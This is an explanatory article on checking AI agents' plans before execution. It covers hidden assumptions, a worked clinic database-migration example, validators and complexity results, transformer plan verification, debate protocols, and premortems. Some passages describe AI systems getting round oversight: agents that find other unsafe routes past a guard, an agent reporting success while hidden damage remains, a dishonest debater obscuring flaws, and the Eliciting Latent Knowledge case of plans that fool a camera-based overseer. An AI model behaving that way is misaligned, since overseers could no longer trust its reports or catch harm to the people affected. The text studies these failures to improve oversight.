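# Checking AI-Proposed Plans Before They Are Carried Out: Methods and Evidence

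## How plans fail, and five ways to check them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or changing records, and takes them through software tools. Many agents write a plan before they act. Plan checking means looking for reasons such a plan would fail while there is still time to change it. The practice borrows from automated planning (a branch of AI at least as old as the 1970s), military planning, and the routines of engineers who run large websites. These fields sometimes use the same word for different things, so the definitions come first.

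### Plans, preconditions and hidden assumptions

A plan is a sequence of actions proposed to reach a goal, written down before anyone acts. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, pairs each action with the state of the world just before it. This matters because the same action can work in one state and fail in another. A precondition is anything that must be true for an action to be possible or to have its intended effect, and an effect is a change the action makes. For example, a cook needs a knife in hand to chop a lettuce (precondition), and the result is chopped lettuce (effect). Planning researchers have described actions by listing their preconditions and effects since STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built in 1971.

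The two lists are enough to define when a plan is valid. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) uses a function γ(s, a) that gives the state after action a in state s. The function is undefined when the action is not applicable in that state. A plan is executable if, starting from the initial state s₀, every state s₁ = γ(s₀, a₁), s₂ = γ(s₁, a₂), and so on through the last action is defined. It is valid if the last state also satisfies the goal. A task is solvable if it has at least one valid plan.

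An infeasible plan cannot reach its goal under actual conditions and within limits such as time, money or disk space. The task may still be solvable by another plan. For example, a plan to row across a river in a boat without oars is infeasible, even if you could cross by a bridge half a mile upstream.

Most of the difficulty comes from "the world as it is." In a benchmark, γ is a file that somebody wrote, but outside the benchmark nobody has such a file, and nobody could finish writing one. John McCarthy's *Circumscription* calls this the qualification problem. A rowboat can get you across a river if it has oars and rowlocks, if none of them is broken, and if they fit each other. However many conditions you list, someone can think of another, such as that the boat doesn't leak. McCarthy's answer is that people assume, and have to assume, that nothing prevents an action unless they know of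 something that does. Every plan relies on such assumptions, and a check re-examines some of them.

A hidden assumption is a condition the plan needs but does not state. *HiddenLens* (Singh, Suman and Patidar, 2026) defines hidden assumptions in software requirements as A = W \ E, where W is everything a competent engineer would need to be true for the text to work and E is everything the text states. The definition also applies to plans. It separates hidden assumptions from vagueness and ambiguity, which a reader can trace to particular words, such as "quickly" in "copy the file quickly", or "the server" in "copy it to the server" when there are two servers. A hidden assumption is missing from the text, so the reader has no word to question. What counts as one also depends on the trade, since a database administrator sees gaps in a migration plan that a doctor does not.

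Requests to agents have the same gaps. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) built 205 scenarios in which a simple request carries an unstated constraint that the agent could discover by looking around. The best of the 16 models they tested early in 2026 passed 48.3% of the scenarios.

Only some of a plan's unstated assumptions are worth checking. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that the research institute RAND developed for the US Army. It defines an assumption as important if the plan would have to change significantly were the assumption false. To find such assumptions, planners take a statement of what the organisation will do and ask what must be true of the world for that to be the right choice. When Dewar and colleagues applied the method to an Army doctrine document, with its drafters available for interview,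 they identified 23 assumptions, 8 of them implicit. They concede that planners cannot know when the list is complete.

### Wrong plan, wrong goal, bad execution

A project can fail even when its plan was feasible. *Learning from errors and failure in educational contexts* summarises the psychologist James Reason's distinctions, which most later writers use. Slips and lapses are failures to carry out a plan that would have worked. Mistakes happen earlier, in choosing the objective or the means. *What do family physicians consider an error?* describes a simpler version used in medicine, which separates an "error of execution" from an "error of planning".

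Plan checking examines whether the chosen steps would achieve the goal if someone carried them out exactly as written. If they would not, the plan is at fault. If they would have worked but a technician typed the wrong server name, the fault is in the execution. If everything works and the organisation regrets the result, it chose the wrong goal, which a feasibility check is not designed to detect.

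### Immediate, latent and irreversible failures

In an immediate failure, a false precondition blocks a step at once, as when a cook starts to chop a lettuce, finds there is no knife, and has to get one. In a latent failure, every step appears to succeed and the damage shows only later, as when a cook forgets the baking powder and the cake comes out flat. Both examples come from *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark that counts latent failures in cooking plans written by language models. *SIMMER* calls a failure irreversible when no later action can repair it. Salt missing from a soup can be added at the table, but a salad cut on a board that has just held raw chicken stays contaminated.

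Lu and colleagues treat irreversible failures as a subset of latent ones. In software, a failure can be irreversible without being latent, because a command that stops halfway with an error may already have deleted something.

Agents can often recover from immediate failures, at least when they can read the error and try again. Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, replayed agents' tool calls one at a time and marked the first call that could not run, whether because its format was wrong, it relied on a result that did not exist, or a precondition was false. On one benchmark, agents following an unchecked plan reached the right final state in 94% of tasks, but only 47% of their runs were free of invalid calls. At least another 47% of runs therefore included an invalid call and still reached the right state.

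An agent cannot recover this way from a latent failure, because there is no error to read. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, calls these silent failures and shows that the form of an action can determine whether a failure is silent. Suppose an agent means to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file, but the file has since shifted by one line. The edit overwrites the wrong lines and the tool reports success. In Althoubi's tests, a one-line shift caused edits addressed by line number to silently corrupt 99.1% of files. With the same out-of-date picture of the file, edits that quoted the old text and went ahead only on a single exact match never caused silent corruption; they failed with an error.

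### The clinic's database

The examples from here on use one invented case. A clinic keeps its appointments in a database on an ageing server and asks an AI agent to move the database to a new server over a weekend. The agent proposes a ten-step plan.

1. On Friday at 18:00, take the public booking page offline.
2. Stop the reminder service, which texts patients the day before an appointment.
3. Log in with the "test" credentials, empty the tables there, and load fifty sample appointments to rehearse the import.
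4. Export the live database to one file, using the export command's compression option.
5. Copy the file to the new server and unpack it.
6. Load it into the new database.
7. Compare the number of appointments in the new database with the number in the file.
8. Point the clinic's programs at the new server.
9. Restart the reminder service.
10. On Sunday at 20:00, put the booking page back online and wipe the old server.

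It reads well. It even has a rehearsal and a verification step. It also rests on six things that it does not mention.

| Hidden assumption | Step | What happens if it is false | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The compression option exists in the installed version | 4 | The command stops with an error | Immediate |
| The new server has enough disk space | 5 | Unpacking stops partway through the night | Immediate |
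| Nobody writes to the old database during the copy | 4–8 | The out-of-hours phone desk, which does not use the booking page, enters appointments that never reach the new server | Latent; irreversible after step 10 |
| The "test" credentials point to the test system | 3 | The agent empties the live tables | Latent; irreversible without a backup |
| Restarting the reminder service sends no duplicate messages | 9 | The record of sent texts stayed on the old server, so patients get their reminders twice | Latent; irreversible |
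| The new server copes with Monday's load | 10 | Bookings stall at eight on Monday morning | Latent; no old server to go back to |

An agent that runs the plan and fixes errors as they appear will deal with the option and the disk space. It can then finish on Sunday evening and report success while the other four problems remain. Step 7 would not help, because it compares the new database with the export file. If the agent had emptied the live tables at step 3 and exported the fifty sample appointments, the numbers would still match. Step 10 is especially harmful because it removes the old server. While that server exists, staff can recover the phone desk's bookings, or switch back on Monday if the new machine is too slow.

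### Five methods, from the text outwards

Dantas and colleagues sort checks by whether they happen before, during, or after execution. Sorting them by how much of the real world each check involves is more useful for finding hidden assumptions.

In a premortem, reviewers imagine that the plan has already failed and explain why, working only from its text and their own experience. For example, they might explain why the clinic cannot find its appointments at noon on Monday. RAND's method includes a similar exercise, in which planners treat a plausible failure of an important assumption as certain and rethink the plan accordingly.

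A critic is a language model that looks for faults in a plan by reading it. It can be the model that wrote the plan, called a second time. It too has only the text to work from. Its training data may include the fact that reminder services usually keep a record of what they have sent, but neither that data nor the plan shows where this clinic keeps that record. A critic with a tool, such as one that looks up free disk space, does more than read, so results for critics with and without tools should be considered separately.

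A simulation runs the plan step by step through a world model, which is anything that predicts the state after an action, from hand-written rules to another language model. The strictest version is a validator, a program that computes the chain of states s₀, s₁, s₂ from a formal description and reports the first step that is not applicable. The result is exact for that description, but it can't reveal problems caused by something the description omits. For example, if the description leaves out the phone desk, the simulation won't show the bookings that go missing there.

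A dry run uses the real tools without changing anything. Many commands have a mode that reports what they would do. Running the clinic's plan in this mode would reveal a missing option, because the check uses the real export command. But since a dry run changes nothing, later steps run without the changes that earlier steps should have made. For example, step 5 copies nothing, so step 6 has no file to load.

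A staged rollout carries out a small part of the plan for real and widens only if nothing goes wrong. The clinic might move one doctor's appointments and work with them for a week. Engineers call this canarying. In Google's *Canarying Releases*, it means applying a change to only part of a service for a limited period and evaluating how it does there.

This last method does run part of the plan, and one doctor's patients bear the consequences. It belongs with the others because it comes before the main commitment, while nothing has changed for the remaining doctors and the clinic can still call off the move. It can also reveal facts that nobody thought to include in a plan or a model. But it needs a plan that can be carried out in parts. A trial with one doctor's bookings shows little about how the system will handle Monday's full load, and if the "test" credentials actually lead to a live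 table, emptying it can't be tried on a small scale first.

### Scoring a check

A check can pass a faulty plan, which is a miss, or reject a sound one, which is a false alarm. It is best to avoid the term "false positive", because Althoubi uses it for a false alarm, while papers that count "sound" as the positive answer use it for a miss. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, does not distinguish between these errors. As an invented example, suppose that 20 out of 200 plans are faulty.

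| Check | Faulty plans caught | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every plan | 0 | 20 | 0 | 90% |
| Finds most faults, with some false alarms | 15 | 5 | 27 | 84% |
| Rejects every plan | 20 | 0 | 180 | 10% |

The check that approves every plan has the highest accuracy because most plans are sound. The middle check catches 75% of the faulty plans and wrongly rejects 15% of the sound ones, and most people moving a database would prefer it. They might not keep using it, though, because 27 of its 42 rejections are wrong.

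A checker can score well on some real test sets by giving the same answer every time. In the benchmark of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, 10 of the 50 tasks are unsolvable, so a system that called every task feasible would be right about 80% of the time. The systems they tested came close to doing this, recognising the unsolvable tasks in under 10% of episodes. Althoubi's collection of shell commands has 7,944 invalid commands and 1,986 valid ones, so a system that rejected every command would score 80%.

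Althoubi avoids this problem by reporting the two errors separately. Before each command runs, a program checks its syntax, whether the tool is installed and whether the options exist. The program caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and raised false alarms on 10.0% of the valid ones. The syntax and installation checks caught half of all the errors with no false alarms. Every false alarm came from the options check, which compares a command with the tool's help text, and help text is sometimes incomplete. The clinic needs the options check at step 4, and it caught 91.6% of invalid options. It would not help at step 3, where the command is valid but the database is the wrong one.

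The harm from each error depends on the plan. A false alarm at the clinic might waste an hour of somebody's Friday, while a miss might wipe out every scheduled appointment, so the clinic should accept many false alarms. That reasoning has a limit, though, because an agent whose plan is rejected will usually produce another. In one study that Dantas and colleagues review, a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions as agents worked, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

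Counting plans also hides how many faults a check found in each. If a critic rejects the clinic's plan because of the compression option, that counts as one faulty plan caught and none missed, even though the critic found only one of the six assumptions. The share of faults found, here one in six, is the better measure for hidden assumptions, but it requires a complete list of the faults. Experimenters get one by planting faults themselves or by having someone annotate the texts beforehand. Singh and colleagues used annotation, with 847 assumptions listed for 312 software requirements. They report that their tool found 78% of the listed assumptions in its test set and that 81% of its own proposals were correct. In the annotation workflow they describe, a language model produced the lists, so the 78% is a share of the assumptions one model listed. Their tool also starts from words that look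 underspecified, such as "quickly", so it may miss assumptions in an instruction like "copy the file to the new server", which has no such words.

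## What theory says about checking a plan on paper

A validator has no misses and no false alarms if its description of the world is right. Most of the theory concerns cases where that description is incomplete or the checker can't work through it step by step.

### How a validator works

The best-known validator is VAL, which originated in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1* (Howey and Long, 2003). The organisers of a planning competition had given an exact meaning to PDDL, a language for describing actions and starting states. Once researchers agreed on what counted as a valid plan, they could write a program to check one.

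A validator checks a plan made of simple steps by working through its actions in order. Lin, Olz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification*, split an action's effects into the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. An action a is applicable in state s if s contains all its preconditions. The next state is s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a), which is s with the deleted facts removed and then the added facts put in. The validator repeats this for each action, then checks that the last state contains every goal fact.

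One example is the export, copy and load steps in the clinic's plan. At the start, the appointments are on the old server and the new server has free space. The goal is to have the appointments in the new database.

| Action | Preconditions | Deletes | Adds | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | | data on old, space on new |
| Export | data on old | nothing | file on old | data on old, space on new, file on old |
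| Copy and unpack | file on old, space on new | space on new | file on new | data on old, file on old, file on new |
| Load | file on new | nothing | data on new | data on old, file on old, file on new, data on new |

The plan is valid because every precondition held when the validator reached its action, and the last state contains the goal. If the last two actions were swapped, the validator would stop at "load" and report that "file on new" was missing.

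Suppose a database administrator points out that loading also needs free space, because the new tables must be stored alongside the unpacked file. If "space on new" is added to the preconditions of "load", the same plan fails at its third action, because copying used up the space. The result of the check changes only because the description of "load" changed.

VAL can also treat disk space as a number that falls while the copy runs. Howey and Long describe such a quantity as a polynomial in time and look for the moments when it crosses a forbidden value. They accept only methods that are guaranteed to find every such moment, which requires them to restrict what a user may describe. For example, they rule out two quantities that each affect how the other changes.

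### What the check costs

One pass through a plan of 1,000 steps takes 1,000 updates. Lin and colleagues therefore place the problem in P, the class of problems a computer can solve in time bounded by a polynomial in the size of the input. If the model is complete and each action has one definite result, length alone does not make a plan hard to check.

Checking a plan can become hard when the plan must follow a procedure manual. Suppose the clinic's manual breaks "move the database" into smaller tasks, allows several versions of each, and leaves some of the order open. Deciding whether a given list of actions follows the manual is then NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose "yes" answers a computer can confirm quickly. If the manual fixes the order of all the tasks, the check is back in P.

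A more common problem is not knowing the starting state. *Answer Set Planning* (2022) uses a standard puzzle in which an agent has to make a bomb safe by dunking it in a toilet that may be clogged. Dunking works only if the toilet is clear, but flushing and then dunking works either way. Planning researchers call such a plan conformant, which *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (2014) defines as valid from every possible starting state. If k yes-or-no facts are unknown, there can be 2^k starting states. The clinic's six hidden assumptions give 64, which a validator can check quickly, but forty unknown facts give about 1.1 trillion.

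Probably no method avoids this in general. One bad starting state and one pass through the plan are enough to justify a rejection, but there is no known short proof to justify an approval. Problems whose "no" answers have short, easily checked proofs make up the class coNP. Checking a conformant plan is coNP-complete (among the hardest problems in the class) once the effects of actions can depend on the unknown facts, even if the plan is short. To see why, let the unknown facts be the variables of a logical formula, and let the actions compute the formula's value piece by piece. The plan then succeeds from every start exactly when the formula is true for every setting of its variables, and deciding that is the standard coNP-complete problem.

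Checking a plan is harder still when outcomes have probabilities. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) uses the example of a sand castle. Digging a moat succeeds half the time. Building the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 behind a moat and 1/4 without one. For the plan "dig, dig, build", the moat exists by the third step with probability 3/4, so the plan succeeds with probability 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.4375. This calculation is easy with one moat, but with many uncertain facts that affect each other, the number of possible histories grows very quickly. Deciding whether a fixed plan exceeds a given probability of success is PP-complete. A typical PP-complete problem is to decide whether more than half of all settings of a formula's variables make it true. The checker therefore has to weigh all the possible histories, whereas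 a single counterexample is enough to reject a plan in the conformant case.

Sampling gets around some of this. Littman and colleagues note that a program can generate a random next state with little computation, by flipping a weighted coin for each fact in turn. A thousand simulated runs will estimate a plan's chance of success to within about three percentage points, but they will usually miss rare disasters. If a plan wipes the records once in 10,000 runs, there is about a 90% chance that this won't happen in any of the thousand.

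The same paper also has a small result in favour of checking while a plan is carried out. A sand-castle plan that checks for a moat after each dig, and builds as soon as there is one, succeeds with probability 0.469 and digs 1.75 times on average instead of twice.

All these results concern a plan that somebody has already written, and deciding whether a task has any valid plan is harder. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and possibly an enormous amount of time. Even the shortest valid plan may be exponentially long, and so too long for a person to read. Finding a fault in the clinic's plan is therefore much easier than showing that the clinic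 can't move its database, and a checker that has only found a fault should not report that the move is impossible.

Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that these classes get harder in this order. The results all concern worst cases, so real plans may be easier to check. Looking up unknown facts also makes checking easier, because each one halves the number of possible starting states. Looking up thirty of the forty leaves 1,024 passes.

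### The description is never finished

Looking things up requires a list of things to look up, and McCarthy's qualification problem means that nobody can complete that list.

Validators handle this badly because of two conventions that make them fast. In Bylander's model, as in most, any relevant fact that the starting state does not list is false, and an action changes only facts that its lists mention. A condition that nobody thought of is therefore left out of the calculation rather than counted as unknown. If whoever wrote the description forgot to connect the clinic's phone desk to anything, a validator would overlook it in all 64 starting states.

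Circumscription, McCarthy's formal version of assuming that nothing prevents an action, makes the gap explicit. It assumes that the only obstacles are those the known facts imply, so a new fact can overturn its conclusions. In ordinary logic, adding a premise never does this. Under circumscription, we can no longer conclude that the rowboat will get across once we learn that it leaks. A "valid" verdict on a real plan is provisional in the same way, and it no longer holds once somebody mentions the phone desk, even though the plan's steps haven't changed.

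Writing down more preconditions is the obvious remedy, and it helps, but each added condition that nobody has looked up doubles the number of possible starting states. A sensible division of labour is for someone to name each condition, someone or something to look up whether it is true, and the validator to check the plan against the recorded conditions, which is the only part theory guarantees.

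### Which plans a transformer can learn to check

A language model reading a plan has no table of states unless it builds one. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) studied when a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can learn to check long plans after training only on short ones. They found that it depends on how the actions behave.

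Sarrof and colleagues give the example of a bag of coloured balls. One action puts red balls into the bag and another removes all the red ones. Suppose the bag starts without red, and the rules forbid adding red when it is already there or removing it when it is not. Additions and removals must then alternate, so a checker can count them, and the bag contains red if there has been one more addition than removals. Sarrof and colleagues call a domain well-formed if every listed effect of an action changes something in this way. Counting also works in delete-free domains, where actions only ever make facts true, because a fact stays true once an action has made it true. Transformers are good at counting over a text, and Sarrof and colleagues prove that they can learn to check plans in both types of domain at lengths beyond their training.

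When redundant actions are allowed, two plans with the same number of additions and removals can end differently: "add, remove, add" leaves red in the bag, but "add, add, remove" leaves none. The checker therefore has to find the last action that affected the colour, and the paper proves that for some domains of this type the learned check will not generalize to longer plans.

The experiments fit the theory. Sarrof and colleagues trained small networks on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of up to 200. Half the plans were valid, so guessing would score 50%. At the training lengths, accuracy was nearly perfect on both the well-formed version of the bag puzzle and the version with redundant actions. On plans of 181 to 200 actions, with the number of objects held fixed, accuracy was 99% on the well-formed version and 64% on the version with redundant actions.

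The networks did no better than chance on a harder case, a puzzle in which pressing a light flips it and its neighbours, so the result of each press depends on what was lit before. When the researchers replaced "press this light" with a separate action for each combination of lit and unlit neighbours, accuracy became nearly perfect. Each step of the rewritten plan therefore includes what its author believes about the current state. Althoubi's file edits that quote the old text follow the same principle, which seems a good one for plans generally.

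Many real commands can be redundant, because engineers like commands that are safe to repeat. For example, "stop the service" does nothing if the service has already stopped. Counting stops and starts therefore won't show whether the clinic's reminder service is running.

The result is narrower than its title might suggest. It concerns networks that give a verdict without writing out any reasoning, so it does not apply to a critic that writes down the state after each step. The proofs concern checking plans, not producing them. They assume an idealised form of training and do not cover rotary position encoding, a common way of representing each word's position. The networks also received a complete description of the puzzle, so the result does not address hidden assumptions.

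### The arithmetic of length

Longer plans are harder to check reliably, even if the checker handles each step equally well at any length. If each step has an independent chance p of containing a fault, a plan of n steps is flawless with probability (1 − p)^n. If the checker has an independent chance q of raising a false alarm on each sound step, it flags a flawless plan with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. The number of pairs of steps that might interfere with each other is n(n − 1)/2.

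| Steps | Flawless plans, at 1% faults per step | Flawless plans flagged, at 1% false alarms per step | Pairs of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 10% | 45 |
| 30 | 74% | 26% | 435 |
| 100 | 37% | 63% | 4,950 |

To keep 90% of 100-step plans flawless, the planner would have to cut its fault rate to about 0.1% per step. The checker needs a similar improvement to keep its false alarms at 10%, but setting it to flag fewer steps will usually make it miss more faults.

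A pass is also weaker evidence that a plan is sound when the plan is long. Suppose a check finds each fault with probability one half and never raises a false alarm. Of the plans it passes, 5% are faulty when plans have 10 steps and 40% are faulty when they have 100. Yet the share of faulty plans it misses falls from 49% to 38%, because a longer faulty plan tends to contain more faults and the check needs to find only one. A paper that reported only the share of faulty plans caught would therefore make the check look better on long plans, even though more of the long plans it passes are faulty.

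The 37% figure depends heavily on the assumption that faults are independent. Faults often come in groups, as when one wrong belief about a server spoils five steps. If faults arrive in groups of five, at the same average of one fault per 100 steps, about 82% of 100-step plans are flawless. Real plans may therefore do better or worse than the 37%, which is only an illustration.

The 4,950 pairs are a problem for a reader who compares steps from memory. Most of the pairs don't interact, though, and a validator never has to list them because it tracks the state that earlier steps leave behind. In the clinic's plan, the worst pair is the rehearsal and the export. Each step looks fine alone, but the rehearsal empties the live tables at step 3, which spoils the file that the export produces at step 4.

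### What a second checker adds

If two checkers each miss 30% of faults and their misses are independent, the pair misses 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of faults. More generally, if both have miss rate m and their misses have correlation ρ, the joint miss rate is m² + ρm(1 − m). For the same two checkers, the joint miss rate rises to 19.5% at a correlation of 0.5 and to 30% at a correlation of 1, where the second checker adds nothing.

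A more informative model of the overlap treats faults that come from hidden assumptions separately. Suppose that 20% of the faults depend on facts that appear in neither the plan nor the checkers' general knowledge, such as where this clinic stores its record of sent texts. Every checker that only reads will miss those. Suppose each checker also independently misses 12.5% of the remaining faults through carelessness, for a total of 30%. Two such checkers together miss 21.25%, and ten miss about 20%, because extra readers catch faults that others overlooked but not faults that depend on facts none of them have.

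Adding a second checker also increases false alarms. If each checker independently rejects 15% of sound plans, and one objection is enough to stop a plan, two checkers reject nearly 28% of sound plans. A second call to the same model costs little, but correlated misses seem most likely in that case. A checker that can query the server is a better second opinion than another that only reads the plan, even if it is less accurate overall, because it misses different flaws.

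### The case for critics who argue

The checkers discussed so far have no stake in the result. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, with training that rewards the side the judge believes. In one example, about choosing a holiday, the first debater recommends Bali. The second has an incentive to find flaws, so it exposes a hidden assumption by objecting that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The first replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

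Applied to plans, the argument needs four premises:

1. One failing step is enough to refute a plan.
2. If a step fails, the critic can find it.
3. The judge can tell whether a single step fails, once the critic points to it.
4. The critic gains from naming real faults and loses from inventing them.

If all four hold, a plan that survives a determined critic is sound, and the judge never has to read all of it. A procedure in Bylander's proof shows how little the judge might need to read. To decide whether a plan of length N leads from one state to another, the procedure picks a state for the halfway point and asks the same question about each half. In a debate version, the proposer names the halfway state and the critic chooses which half to dispute. After ten rounds, a dispute about 1,024 steps has shrunk to one step, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues proved that, with ideal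 debaters, a judge who can do only fast computations could settle any question in PSPACE this way, including whether a task has any plan at all.

The premise that a single failing step refutes a plan is true by the definition of a valid plan, but it holds less well in practice. Rezaeian and colleagues found that agents recover from many immediate failures, so a critic who points to a missing command-line option has shown that the plan is wrong as written, but perhaps not that it would fail. Whether the premise about incentives holds depends on training. A critic rewarded for every rejection will raise false alarms, and the judge has to be good enough to penalize them. The premise about the judge is often easy to satisfy when the flaw is a hidden assumption, since one login shows which system the "test" credentials give access to.

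Barnes and Christiano (2020) challenged the remaining premise, that the critic can find the fault, in *Debate Update: Obfuscated Arguments Problem*. Suppose the proposer claims that the clinic's new server will handle Monday's load, and supports this with 200 smaller claims about query times, memory and network delays. The critic has good evidence that servers of this size stall, so it is confident that the conclusion is false. But it can't tell which of the 200 claims is wrong, and the proposer may not know either. The critic therefore doesn't know which half to choose in the halving game.

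A clearer example comes from arithmetic, where a quick test can show that a number hundreds of digits long is not prime without revealing any of its factors. A dishonest debater can claim the number is prime and split that claim into many smaller ones, each stating that no factor lies in a certain range. One of these is false, but an honest opponent may have no practical way to find out which.

If the judge accepts the objection "one of these claims is wrong, but I can't say which", a dishonest critic can use it to defeat any long, honest argument. If the judge rejects it, dishonest proposers can win by making their arguments long. Whichever side is dishonest, the judge sees a long list of plausible claims and a critic who can't point to a bad one.

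Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) gave a partial reply in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. The original proof allowed the honest debater unlimited computing power. Their protocols need only an honest debater who can carry out a procedure for the task once, step by step, while the judge checks a small part of it. This restores the missing premise wherever such a procedure exists. A critic with a complete description of the clinic's servers could use it to simulate the plan, find the first state that differs from the proposer's account, and steer the halving game to that point. But the reply does not apply if the judgement about Monday's load rests on a pattern that the critic learned from many examples and can't spell out as a procedure.

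The same three researchers tried a different repair in 2025, in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. A prover divides its claim into smaller claims, as before. Its opponent, the estimator, assigns a probability to each one instead of having to find the false one. The prover can then dispute the estimates. If the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, it can't exploit the estimator's ignorance, because it can't tell which estimates are wrong. The honest side can then win with computing power comparable to its opponent's.

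This guarantee depends on a stability assumption: small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not change the verdict on the main claim by much. Evidence from many overlapping sources has that property, but long plans often lack it. When 100 steps must all succeed, raising the chance of each from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance of the whole plan from 37% to 90%. So the repair looks weakest for long chains of necessary steps, unless the plan has backups and checkpoints that make it less dependent on any single step.

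None of these protocols supplies facts that both debaters lack. If neither knows about the phone desk, neither can bring it up, however long they debate.

### When the predicted outcome looks good

Sometimes the system has relevant information that the people checking its plan never see. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the security camera would show after each possible sequence of actions, and people approve the sequences whose predicted video looks right. Two of the sequences produce identical videos, but one ends with the diamond safe and the other ends with the diamond gone and a picture of it in front of the camera.

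To predict the video accurately, the system may need to represent internally that the diamond is gone. People could train a second component, a reporter, to answer questions such as "is the diamond still there?", using cases in which they know the answer. But a reporter that translates what the predictor represents would do no better on those cases than one that works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. The two reporters disagree only where people are mistaken, and people have no correct labels for those cases to train on. Christiano and colleagues examined a series of training methods meant to favour the first kind of reporter, and for each they could construct a case in which the method might fail.

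In the clinic example, the comparison of appointment counts at step 7 plays the role of the camera. A simulation of the plan could correctly predict that the two counts will match, even though neither includes the phone desk's bookings. Adding those bookings to the display would fix that omission. But if the agent searches many plans for the one with the best predicted display, it will also favour plans whose damage the updated display doesn't show, and a longer search gives it more chances to find one.

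## Experiments with people: premortems and organised dissent

The people who work where a plan will be carried out often know facts that a checker reading only the plan does not. A clerk on the clinic's phone desk knows that the desk takes bookings all weekend, but this helps only if the clerk hears about the plan and speaks up. Premortems and appointed critics are two ways to get people to speak up. Researchers have tested both, mostly by measuring how confident people feel or how many problems they list. They have rarely checked whether the problems were real.

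### Klein's procedure

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem as the reverse of a postmortem, in which the team looks for causes of failure while the project can still be saved. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the exercise briefly. *The Pre-Mortem*, a US National Weather Service guide drawn from an earlier book of Klein's, adds timings. The exercise takes about an hour in total.

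1. The team gets to know the plan.
2. The leader pretends to look into a crystal ball and announces that the plan has failed completely. The ball doesn't show why.
3. Everyone spends three minutes writing down reasons for the failure, alone, including reasons that would normally seem impolitic.
4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and someone records it where all can see. The rounds continue until nobody has anything left.
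5. The team deals with the two or three most serious items and sets a later meeting for the rest.
6. Every three or four months, the team rereads the list to see whether any of the problems are emerging.

EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), a guide from a group of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, explains that having people write their reasons silently stops the most vocal from steering everyone else's thoughts. Taking one reason per turn stops the first speaker from listing all the reasons before others can contribute. EFCOG also suggests inviting a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project.

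Klein gives two cases. In the first, a team was preparing to give military planners some new algorithms. A member who had been silent through a long kickoff meeting wrote that the software would take hours to run on certain laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. In the second, an executive pointed out that a corporate review was due before the team could prepare its business case. Nobody had mentioned time constraints in the 90-minute kickoff meeting.

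In both cases somebody in the room already knew the missing fact, so who attends matters at least as much as the exercise of imagining failure. If the clinic's premortem includes the phone desk, someone will probably mention the weekend bookings. The technician who set up the "test" credentials may remember what they connect to. But a premortem can only raise the question of whether the new server will cope with Monday's load, because nobody has tried it.

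### Search or permission

One of Klein's two explanations of why the exercise should work is that it changes how people search for problems. According to the NWS guide, people who worry about a plan still assume, without noticing, that it will work, which limits the problems they think of. If they start by assuming the plan has failed, they have to explain why.

The other explanation is that a premortem gives people permission to voice doubts, which *Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure* (2015) calls "legitimizing doubts". McDermott, who works at the research organisation MITRE, saw a demonstration of people's reluctance to speak up in a class that Klein taught in 2022. Klein handed out an agenda and asked for questions or comments, but nobody offered any. When Klein then asked who had silently questioned the agenda, hands shot up. The story illustrates the reluctance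 but doesn't show that a premortem overcomes it.

The difference matters for plans written by an AI. If the benefit comes from search, one person working alone should get it, and perhaps a language model would too. The premortem prompt in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) is based on that idea. If the benefit comes from permission, it may shrink when a program wrote the plan, because reviewers have less reason to be polite to a program. It might not shrink much if the reviewer's manager chose the program, because the reviewer may still hesitate to criticise the plan.

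### The 30% claim

Klein's article cites one piece of research, by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). According to Klein, it found that imagining a future event has already happened makes people 30% better able to "correctly identify reasons" for it. In *The premortem*, Collins compares this claim with the 1989 experiments, in which people gave about 30% more reasons when they imagined that an event had certainly happened than when they considered that it might happen. Mitchell and colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons.

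The experiment therefore supports a claim about quantity, and Klein added the word "correctly". Suppose a reviewer of the clinic's plan lists ten problems when asked what might go wrong, and thirteen in a premortem. If the three extra problems are a power cut, a burst pipe and a strike, the list is 30% longer but doesn't include any more of the plan's six hidden assumptions.

Other publications have repeated the stronger version anyway. EFCOG cites Klein's article for an increase of "up to 30%" in the ability to identify risks. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), written for people who build machine-learning systems, repeats the figure as an increase in the ability to identify the reasons for future outcomes.

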